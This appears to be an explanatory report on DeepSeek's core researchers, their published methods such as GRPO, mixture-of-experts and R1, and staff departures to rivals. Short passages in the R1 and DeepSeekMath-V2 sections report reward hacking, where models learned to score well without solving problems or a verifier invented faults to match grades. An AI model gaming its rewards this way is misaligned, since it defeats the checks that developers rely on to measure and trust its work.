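# DeepSeek's core researchers: their work, who has left, and what they have said about AGI

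## Who are DeepSeek's core researchers, and how can an outsider tell?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer born in 1985 who had made his money in quantitative trading, founded it in July 2023. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded the company until outside investors joined in 2026. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Soon afterwards, Nvidia's shares lost about a sixth of their value in one day. DeepSeek's other models include V2 (May 2024), V3 (December 2024), V4 (April 2026) and V4.1-Flash (September 2026). The company still has only a few hundred employees.

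All of these are language models. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write answers, essays or computer code. What it learns is stored as numbers called parameters, or weights, and V3 has 671 billion of them. DeepSeek publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download a model, run it and modify it. Such models are usually called open-weight. DeepSeek's own people tend to say "open source", although the company does not release its training data.

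Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training. The model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a computer can check the result. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that in R1's training, a correct solution received a reward of 1 and anything else received 0.

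DeepSeek's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. High-Flyer announced the venture with that goal in April 2023, before DeepSeek had a name. In June 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'* (Hale, 2026) reported a hiring drive with the same aim. A month later, *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Li, 2026) described DeepSeek as still ranking research above revenue.

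### Reading the author lists

The author lists of DeepSeek's papers are the best public evidence of who did the work, but they take some practice to read. This report follows the Chinese convention of putting the surname first, while the papers put the given name first, so Guo Daya is listed there as "Daya Guo".

Core researchers are easiest to identify from short papers with only a few authors. These papers generally list the person who did most of the work first, and other researchers cite them by that person's name. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, to "Shao et al., 2024", meaning Shao Zhihong. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits the company's mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few parts of the model work on each piece of text, to "Dai et al., 2024", meaning Dai Damai. Dai is also listed last of five authors on a follow-up paper about the same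 design. Senior researchers often take that place, but the position alone is weak evidence of seniority.

The reports on the large models order their authors differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists them alphabetically by given name under the headings "Research & Engineering" and "Business & Compliance". Xu Anyi comes first because Anyi begins with A. Liang, who runs the company, is listed among the Ws, between Liu Wen and Pang Wenjie.

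Two of DeepSeek's early papers separate a smaller group of "core contributors" from everyone else, which is the closest its publications come to an official statement of who mattered most. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted four core contributors among the 39 authors on the paper for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model from June 2024, and 18 among the 194 on the original R1 paper. All four from the Coder-V2 paper, Guo Daya, Yang Dejian, Zhu Qihao and Shao Zhihong, are also core contributors on R1.

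Even in the R1 paper, the order of names can mislead. Scientists cite the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), as "Guo et al.", which makes Guo look like the lead author. But the first 18 names, which match the number of core contributors, run in nearly alphabetical order by given name, from Daya to Ziyi, and then the alphabet starts again at A. Guo was clearly a core contributor, but being listed first probably owes a lot to alphabetical order. Dai appears in the second run, among the ordinary contributors. An appendix table in Zegart and Johnston's study marks Dai as a core contributor to R1 and leaves Shao, Yang and Zhu unmarked, which contradicts the study's own text, but the order of names supports the text. A Japanese press summary from Nature Asia mistakenly attributes the work to "Zhen Zhang"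 and colleagues, directly above a citation that begins with Guo.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* paper, has one corresponding author, the person who answers for a paper to the journal and its readers. Its supplement gives the address of Liang, DeepSeek's founder, for that purpose. This shows that he publicly took responsibility for the work, but not whether he wrote any of the code.

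The last sign is an asterisk beside the name of someone who has left. The V4 report marks ten people this way, including Guo Daya, Wang Bingxuan, Ruan Chong and Wei Haoran. The asterisk does not show when they left or where they went, and all four names are gone from the V4.1-Flash list five months later. Luo Fuli, another early author, is missing from the V4 list. An absent name can therefore mean that a person left some time ago, or just that the person did not work on that model.

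None of these signs shows how much a person contributed or what rank they hold. The threshold for authorship has also changed. According to Zegart and Johnston, DeepSeek thanked 53 people in business, compliance, data annotation and design in its first paper, in January 2024, without making them authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers. Different Chinese names also often look identical in the Latin alphabet. The V4.1-Flash list contains two people called Yao Li, two called Xinyu Yang and two called Zhixuan Chen, and a few people appear only as initials.

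### Eight names

Seven of the eight people in the table below signed all five of DeepSeek's main papers published between January 2024 and January 2025. The exception, Wei Haoran, is known for a separate line of work. The employers listed for those who have left come from 冯 (2026), *DeepSeek无人创业*, a November article for the Chinese investment news service PEdaily. Some of the credits come from LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of a longer article from around March.

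| Person | Main work at DeepSeek | Last confirmed employer |
|---|---|---|
| Shao Zhihong | First author of the paper that introduced GRPO; core contributor to Coder-V2 and R1 | DeepSeek (September 2026) |
| Guo Daya | Core contributor to Coder-V2 and R1 | ByteDance, as one of the heads of agent work in its Seed unit (from April 2026) |
| Dai Damai | First author of the DeepSeekMoE paper | DeepSeek (September 2026) |
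| Luo Fuli | Author on all five early papers, including V2 and V3 | Xiaomi, as head of its MiMo models (from November 2025) |
| Chen Deli | Author on all five early papers, V4 and V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek (September 2026) |
| Wang Bingxuan | A main author of DeepSeek LLM, the first-generation model | Tencent, in the Hunyuan model team (from late 2025) |
| Ruan Chong | Janus-Pro and other models that handle images as well as text; at High-Flyer before DeepSeek existed | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company, as chief scientist (from January 2026) |
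| Wei Haoran | The DeepSeek-OCR papers, on feeding text to a model as images | None confirmed since leaving DeepSeek in early 2026 |

Shao, Dai and Chen are probably still at DeepSeek, though no source confirms this either way for the last weeks of 2026. All three appear without an asterisk in the V4.1-Flash report of September 2026, which is good evidence that they were there that month. 冯's November article names none of them among the people who have left, and describes departures since the spring as rare.

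### Where the researchers come from

The only systematic attempt to describe the whole group is a 2025 study by Zegart and Johnston from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. They looked up the 223 people listed as authors on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications. They found profiles for 211 and affiliation histories for 201, which they used to reconstruct where each person had studied or worked.

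Of the 201 researchers, 111 had never held an affiliation outside China. Forty-nine had been at an American institution, 31 of them for a single year. A "Key Team" of 31 people had signed all five papers. The authors concluded that China can now train top researchers at home, and that many of those who pass through American universities return to China.

The same two authors published an update in June (Hoover Institution, 2026) that adds the papers on V3.2 and V4, for a total of seven papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers fell only slightly, from 55.2 to 53.5 percent (145 of the 271 whose affiliations are on record). Of the contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Eighty had some American affiliation. Thirteen had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them had also returned to China, so a longer stay did not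 seem to make people more likely to settle in the United States.

The broad finding about domestic training looks reliable, because it would take a great many errors to overturn it. The details about individuals are much less reliable. OpenAlex builds its profiles largely from the names and affiliations on publications, and it can merge two people whose names are spelled the same. The 2025 study names Ge Ruiqi, Wang Peiyi and Wang Bingxuan as examples of researchers who went to the United States and stayed. But Ge and Wang Peiyi are on DeepSeek's author list of September 2026 with no departure mark, and Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent. The study also has Liang moving repeatedly between the two countries, whereas his published biographies put his degrees at Zhejiang University and his career in China. Some of the American employers it attributes to DeepSeek authors, including a children's hospital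 and a fuel-cell company, also suggest errors.

Mistaken identities of this kind would mostly credit researchers with foreign experience they never had, making the group look more international than it is. The catalogue also omits degrees abroad that led to no publication, which has the opposite effect. The figures for returns from the United States deserve less weight than the headline share because they depend on small numbers and on identifying each person correctly.

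The update contains a smaller error. It describes a Key Team of 31 people who appear on all seven papers, the same size as before. Anyone on all seven papers must have been on the first five, so these would have to be the same 31 people. But one of them, Luo Fuli, is not on the V4 list. The other 30 are, so the count should be 30.

The Hoover authors also wanted to correct the popular story that DeepSeek's success came from untested young researchers. In 2025 the median author had 249 citations and the median member of the Key Team had 501, compared with 338 for the median author of a comparable OpenAI report. These are respectable figures, though the median for the whole group was lower than OpenAI's. By 2026 the median for all DeepSeek authors had risen to 681, partly because other researchers often cited DeepSeek's own papers. The popular story was not entirely wrong, since people in a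 field this young can be widely cited before they turn 30. LabIndex relays a separate count of 172 researchers, in which more than 70 percent were under 30 and a similar share had no doctorate.

### How the research is organised

DeepSeek has hardly any job titles to help an outsider pick out the important people. Both 冯 and LabIndex describe a research staff with two levels, Liang and everyone else, and no second-in-command. LabIndex put the research team at a little over a hundred people in early 2026 and compared it to a large university laboratory, with Liang as the academic adviser. He attends every team's meetings, and most weekly meetings are open to members of other teams.

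DeepSeek has three standing groups of a few dozen people each, for model architecture, computing infrastructure and data, but the boundaries between them are loose. Much of the work starts with a problem that somebody wants to solve. Liang has traced multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving technique in V2, to one young researcher's personal interest, and 冯 reports that the company will still put resources into a junior person's good idea.

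Researchers have no performance targets and do not clock in, and most go home between 6 and 7 p.m., unusually early for a leading AI laboratory. Liang's reasoning is that a person can do at most six to eight hours of high-quality work a day, and that tired people make bad decisions that waste expensive computing time. 冯 and LabIndex give this explanation in almost the same terms, so they may well share a source and should not count as independent evidence. The account is also flattering and suits a company trying to recruit.

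It also describes the research side while the rest of the company is changing quickly. In June 2026 DeepSeek advertised 33 kinds of job and said it hoped to at least double the size of every department. In October it merged the teams responsible for its agent software, website, app and developer platform into a product department. The new department immediately began looking for senior product managers, a grade that doesn't exist among the researchers.

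## What did Shao Zhihong, Guo Daya, Dai Damai and their colleagues invent?

Dai Damai's best-known work is about reducing the computation needed to run a large language model. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token, which is a word or piece of a word. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. It can therefore store a lot of knowledge while doing only a fraction of the arithmetic of a dense model the same size.

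In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) pointed out two weaknesses in earlier models of this kind from other laboratories. Most had only 8 or 16 experts, so each expert had to cover unrelated subjects. Several experts also tended to learn the same common knowledge, which wasted parameters.

Their main change was to split each expert into smaller ones. If the router picks two of 16 experts for each token, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and picking eight of the resulting 64 keeps the amount of computation the same but raises the number of possible combinations to about 4.4 billion. Each small expert can then specialise more narrowly. Dai and colleagues also set aside a few shared experts that process every token, so that common knowledge can be held in one place. They credit an earlier form of that idea to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and colleagues.

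A 16-billion-parameter model built this way performed about as well as DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model with roughly 40 percent of the computation. DeepSeek trained both on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the comparison is fairly clean, although the company ran it itself. In a preliminary test, a 145-billion-parameter version matched the dense 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5 percent of the computation. The design saves computation but not memory, because the hardware still has to hold every expert.

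A router can keep choosing the same few experts, leaving the rest untrained. Dai and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. V3 relies mainly on a gentler method, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Each expert has a small bonus that affects its chance of selection, and the bonus rises when the expert receives too few tokens and falls when it receives too many. V3 also keeps a very weak penalty as a safeguard.

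Dai's 16 co-authors include Chen Deli, Luo Fuli, Ruan Chong and Liang Wenfeng, who is listed last. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps the design with minor adjustments, and the larger V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3 percent, on each token.

### Latent attention, V2 and V3

DeepSeek-V2 combined Dai's design with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory. A model uses the earlier tokens to write each new one. It stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them. This store grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory. MLA keeps one much shorter set of numbers per token, from which the model can recover the information in the keys and values.

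DeepSeek's May 2024 paper on V2 reported that the model's key-value cache was 93.3 percent smaller than that of the company's dense 67-billion-parameter model. Part of that reduction came from storing each number at lower precision. The paper also reported 42.5 percent lower training costs, which had more to do with the mixture of experts than with multi-head latent attention (MLA). MLA has no paper of its own, so it has no first author to credit.

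The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presents MLA and DeepSeekMoE as the basic architecture of V3. From V2 to V3, the total number of parameters nearly tripled, from 236 billion to 671 billion, but the number used per token rose by only about three quarters, from 21 billion to 37 billion. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts V3's training at 2.788 million GPU hours, or about $5–6 million. That figure covers the computing time for training the final model, but not salaries or earlier experiments.

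MLA has not lasted as long as the expert design. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) added a component that selects 2,048 earlier tokens for the model to attend to when it processes each new one, instead of the whole text. V4's attention layers use two newer techniques. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the storage that V3.2 would.

### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of an older reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, and its estimates are hard to learn because the reward normally arrives only at the end of the answer. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed the value model and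 instead compared several answers to the same question.

The method has five steps:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question.
2. A reward model or a fixed rule gives each answer $o_i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. This gives the answer's "advantage", $A_i$.
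4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Two brakes keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much credit a single update can earn by changing a token's probability, and the other penalises the model for drifting from a fixed earlier copy of itself, the reference model.

In symbols, the advantage is

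$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and each token $t$ in answer $i$ contributes the term

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The training program averages these terms over the whole answer,

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}$$

and training maximises the average of $S_i$ over the $G$ answers in the group and over many questions.

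Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its old probability. The "clip" function holds that ratio within a range set by $\varepsilon$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift counts.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training pushes the model strongly towards the correct answer and more weakly away from each wrong one. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Questions that are far too easy or far too hard therefore waste computing time.

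Shao and colleagues tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked solutions. The model generated 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions, and a trained reward model scored them. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, which contains primary-school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, which contains competition problems. It also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent on CMATH, a Chinese test that was not part of the reinforcement learning data.

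GRPO is better than PPO mostly because it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to use. In a later comparison on MATH in *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO with a commonly used default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning.

### Who invented GRPO

The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* credits Song Junxiao with proposing GRPO, writing the first implementation and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. Wang Peiyi and Xu Runxin then refined the algorithm. Some profiles credit GRPO to Guo Daya, but the papers do not support this. *DeepSeekMath* lists him as one of four core contributors, along with Shao, Wang and Zhu Qihao, all three of whom did the work as interns.

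By DeepSeek's own account, Song had the idea for GRPO, but the correct citation, "Shao et al.", doesn't include Song's name. Song is fifth on the DeepSeekMath author list and isn't marked as a core contributor.

The same statement credits Guo and Wang Peiyi equally with creating R1-Zero, the experiment that R1 was based on. They showed that rewarding only the outcome could lead a model to produce long chains of reasoning. Guo also helped keep reinforcement learning stable in mixture-of-experts models. Shao worked on the mathematics tasks and, with Zhu, on choosing the training questions.

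### R1-Zero and R1

The team trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only learned to predict text. They skipped the usual step before reinforcement learning, in which developers show a model many examples of good answers.

The team used fixed rules to reward correct final answers and code that passed its tests. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between special markers, but the rules did not assess the reasoning itself. The team avoided trained reward models for these tasks because of "reward hacking", in which a model learns to score well without solving the problem.

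Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The answers grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent.

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gave R1-Zero's final score as 71.0 percent. The later version and Nature Asia's summary of the journal article give 77.9 percent. Longer training may explain the difference, since the later version describes a jump in performance at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of an answer. R1's own score is 79.8 percent in both versions. These scores are now dated, and by November 2025 DeepSeek's own researchers described the AIME as saturated.

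R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English within a single answer and was weak at general writing. The team built R1 to fix these problems, alternating between training on examples and reinforcement learning. The table shows the results at each stage, with AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of general helpfulness, for comparison.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
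| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Thousands of readable examples of reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Further examples, covering both reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 87.6 |

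The readable examples at first made the model much worse at mathematics, but the later stages recovered the loss. R1's final lead over R1-Zero on AIME 2024 amounts to less than one problem out of 30. The big improvement was in general usefulness, which did require trained reward models. The team used them only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking.

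R1 had a large effect on other researchers' work. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called it "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

It is less clear how much of R1-Zero's reasoning came from reinforcement learning. The R1 paper highlighted an "aha moment", when the model started interrupting itself with "wait" and going back over its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave V3-Base 500 mathematics problems and found that it already did this before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did it more often, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. The expanded R1 paper also says that V3-Base's training data contained a large amount of reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened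 and organised habits the model already had, though the rise from 15.6 to 77.9 percent is still a very large gain.

### The flaws in GRPO and how people fixed them

Liu and colleagues also found two biases in GRPO's formula. The first comes from dividing by the length of the answer, $|o_i|$. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token carries a penalty of 0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so the model's wrong answers can become longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours the short ones.

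The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. If one answer in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24, compared with 0.5 if eight are. Dividing by it therefore scales up the harder question's weight about twice as much as the evenly balanced one's.

Their remedy, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. In tests on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, it made wrong answers much shorter while performing about as well on reasoning. *RL in Name Only* (2025) also found the length bias and traced much of it to training on incorrect answers. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular implementations of PPO, so the problem was not limited to GRPO.

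This casts some doubt on the idea that R1-Zero's lengthening answers showed it was learning to think harder. But it is uncertain how much the bias affected R1-Zero, because the formula in the R1 paper treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length, and the code may not match that formula exactly.

The case against the difficulty bias is weaker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats it as a fault because questions the model answers correctly about half the time carry the most information. But *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports a simulation in which GRPO made relatively faster progress than Dr. GRPO on very easy and very hard questions, and brought the hardest quarter to an average solve rate of 99 percent. Extra weight on hard questions could therefore sometimes be useful, though the simulation reduced each question to a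 single adjustable number, so its results may not apply to real language models.

Other researchers have proposed related methods. RLOO, published in the same month as GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, this gives an advantage of 1 for the first answer and −1/3 for each of the others, which is 4/3 times Dr. GRPO's 0.75 and −0.25. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, among other changes.

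DeepSeek has since revised GRPO. Liu and colleagues had recommended that it stop dividing by the standard deviation and by length, and the version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* drops only the first. The V3.2 team also corrected its estimate of how far the model drifts from the reference model, and found that a weak penalty for drift, or none, sometimes works better for mathematics. The team now excludes wrong answers that the updated model has become much less likely to write, because learning from them can destabilise training.

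Another change addresses a problem that arises when GRPO is used with Dai's design. DeepSeek uses one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two can send the same token to different experts. Training then adjusts experts that weren't used to generate the answer. DeepSeek now records which experts were active during generation and uses the same ones in training, which the V3.2 team found crucial for stability.

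*DeepSeek-V4* gives GRPO a narrower role. The V4 team used it to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. They then trained a single model to imitate the specialists, correcting it on text it had written itself. V3.2 had also learned from specialists, but its training finished with a round of GRPO that covered reasoning, agent work and human preferences together.

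### DeepSeekMath-V2

A model can earn the rewards used to train R1 by reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. These rewards are also of little use for proofs, which may have no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) addressed these problems in *DeepSeekMath-V2* by training a model to judge proofs. Shao is again first author, and the other core contributors are Luo Yuxiang, Lu Chengda and Z.Z. Ren.

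The team collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs and had mathematicians grade a sample of them. A proof earned 1 if complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if fundamentally flawed. They then used GRPO to train a "verifier" to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. The verifier could predict the right grade while inventing the faults, so the team trained a second model to check whether the faults were real. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second model also measured that quality.

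The proof-writing model had to produce a proof and then grade it. The proof counted for 76 percent of the reward and the self-assessment for 24 percent. A worthless proof could still earn the 24 percent if the self-assessment accurately described its flaws, but it earned nothing if the self-assessment rated it perfect. In the last two rounds of training, repeated automatic checks replaced human graders altogether.

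For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These runs used too much computation to be comparable with R1's single attempts at the AIME. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

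## Who has left DeepSeek, and how much has it lost?

Five of DeepSeek's best-known researchers had left by April 2026: Luo Fuli, Wang Bingxuan, Ruan Chong, Wei Haoran and Guo Daya. DeepSeek has confirmed all five departures by putting asterisks beside their names in its papers. It does not say where people go, so other details come from the researchers, their new employers or the press. Most of the press reporting on pay and motives relies on unnamed sources.

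### Luo Fuli and Xiaomi

Luo studied computational linguistics at Peking University and worked at Alibaba's research academy. She joined High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, in 2022, the year before he founded DeepSeek, according to Tech Buzz China's *LUO Fuli (罗福莉)* (2026). The Chinese press often calls her an "AI prodigy", and The Standard's *AI prodigy Luo Fuli joins Xiaomis large model team* describes her as a key developer of DeepSeek-V2. She is one of V2's authors and one of 17 on the DeepSeekMoE paper behind its design, which shows that she took part in important work but not that she led any of it.

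Rumours that Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, wanted to hire Luo Fuli circulated for about a year. The Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had offered her a salary in the tens of millions of yuan to lead its work on large models. Longport later wrote that she was still undecided at that point. The Standard puts the rumoured salary at 10 million yuan, and the two figures may be different translations of the same Chinese phrase, which can mean "around ten million". Neither Luo nor Xiaomi confirmed the offer, according to VnExpress's *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi*.

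In October 2025 a Xiaomi research paper listed Luo Fuli as an "independent researcher". On 12 November she announced on X that she now led Xiaomi's MiMo team (Pandaily, *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team*, 2025), but she did not say when she had started. She had probably left DeepSeek long before, because an author list that seems to date from the first R1 paper, in January 2025, already has an asterisk beside her name, marking her as having left.

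Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in April 2025, seven months before Luo's announcement. In December she presented MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi released as an open model. She said it ranked among the world's top two open models, and TMTPost (2025) reported that it ran three times as fast as DeepSeek-V3.2 and cost less to use. Xiaomi released more MiMo-V2 models in March 2026.

Xiaomi released the MiMo-V2.5 series on 28 April, the same month that DeepSeek-V4 came out. DIGITIMES's *Ex-DeepSeek insider Fuli Luo targets former employer with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5* presented it as a direct challenge to DeepSeek. The Pro version has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them on each token, while the larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion. MiMo-V2.5 Pro beat the larger V4 model on several benchmarks, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under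 MIT license topping benchmarks*.

Less than six months after Luo's announcement, her team had a model that could compete with DeepSeek's best. It is hard to say how much of that was her doing. MiMo-V2.5 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that predicts several tokens at once, and DeepSeek had already published work on both techniques. Xiaomi could have used them without hiring anyone from DeepSeek, although hiring someone who had worked on them probably saved it time.

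### Wang Bingxuan, Ruan Chong and Wei Haoran

Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first-generation model, joined Tencent's Hunyuan team at the end of 2025, according to 冯. Ruan Chong became chief scientist of the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai in January 2026. It is less certain when Ruan left DeepSeek. A revised R1 paper from early January doesn't give Ruan the asterisk that marks people who have left, and the V4 report from April does. That would fit a departure around the turn of the year, but the January paper has no asterisk for Wang either, although Wang had reportedly moved to Tencent by then. DeepSeek's lists can evidently be some weeks out of date.

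Wei Haoran, who led the work on feeding text to a model as images, also has an asterisk in the V4 report. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* counted at least five key researchers who had left since mid-2025 for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance or DeepRoute.ai, and mentioned optical character recognition (reading text from images) as one of the fields affected. Wei may be one of them, but KrASIA gave no names and Feng's list of moves doesn't include Wei, so Wei's current employer is unconfirmed.

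### Guo Daya and ByteDance

Guo, born in 1994, joined DeepSeek in 2023 after finishing his doctorate and left in March 2026. The fullest account of his departure is *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员* (2026), an October commentary by the Chinese outlet 超聚焦 that draws heavily on earlier reporting by the business publication LatePost. Guo reportedly began thinking about leaving in the second half of 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approached him, and Alibaba reportedly offered to put him in charge of post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

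He chose ByteDance. In April the Shanghai news site The Paper confirmed through several sources that he had joined Seed, the company's unit for building foundation models. He became one of the heads of its work on agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools and reacting to the results.

LatePost, citing unnamed sources, reported that Guo's total compensation could average 100 million yuan (about $14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. Wang (2026) repeated the figure for Bloomberg on 16 April in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*. Li Liang, a vice president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, denied the figure the same day. He said that everyone who joins Seed has the same pay structure, with cash plus options in ByteDance and its Doubao business that vest over four years, and that Guo had received no special conditions (Yicai Global, 2026).

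LatePost's figure is unconfirmed, but Li's denial does not rule it out. Li denied an annual salary of nearly 100 million yuan, whereas LatePost's figure was an average that included options. A standard pay structure can also produce a very large sum if the option grant is large, and Li did not say how many options Guo received.

Guo reportedly left because he wanted to work on agents, which were a low priority at DeepSeek, while ByteDance was willing to put substantial resources into them. He has not confirmed this in any of these accounts. The timing makes it plausible, since ByteDance reorganised its agent and coding teams in early 2026. But agents can only have been a low priority relative to other work, because DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025 while Guo was still there, already included agent work in its final round of reinforcement learning.

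DeepSeek hired Cui Tianyi, who had spent nearly nine years at the trading firm Jane Street, to run a new "harness" team. A harness is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. 冯 dates the hire and the new team to May, but Cui's LinkedIn profile gives March as his starting date, according to *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026). If March is right, DeepSeek was already moving towards agents in the month Guo left.

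DeepSeek released its harness as open-source software on 13 August. In a test by the software company Composio, the harness completed 20 of 30 office-software tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code completed 19, both running the same model. A difference of one task means little, but DeepSeek's harness used about 89,000 tokens per task, compared with about 650,000 for Claude Code. In September, Cui advertised roughly 150 vacancies and called that level of demand unprecedented, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). On 16 October he also took charge of the new product department.

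Beyond products, DeepSeek invested in DSec, its platform for training and testing agents, which more than a hundred DeepSeek authors described in a September paper. DSec gives each agent a sandbox, an isolated environment to run commands in. One installation of about 160 machines serves around three million sandboxes a day, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek发新论文，作者超百人* (2026).

It seems doubtful that Guo would be running the product department now if he had stayed, though 超聚焦 raises the possibility. Guo trains models, while Cui's job is to build software around them and manage the people who do that. Cui fills a gap in DeepSeek's products but does not replace what Guo did for its research.

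### Counting the departures

*Core Chinese research team behind cutting-edge AI model R1 remains intact* (2026) counted the asterisks marking contributors who had left DeepSeek in three versions of the R1 paper. The January 2025 version had six, the *Nature* version that September had ten, and the January 2026 revision had five. The headline's claim is based on the revision, which had no asterisks beside the 18 core contributors.

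The total falls from ten to five, so it isn't a running count of everyone who has left. The January 2026 revision also contains two author lists that disagree, with five asterisks in the main text and six in the appendix. The extra asterisk belongs to Ge Ruiqi, whose name appears without one on the V4.1-Flash list in September, so Ge either came back or never left. The appendix list has as many asterisks as the original paper and may have been copied from the list there.

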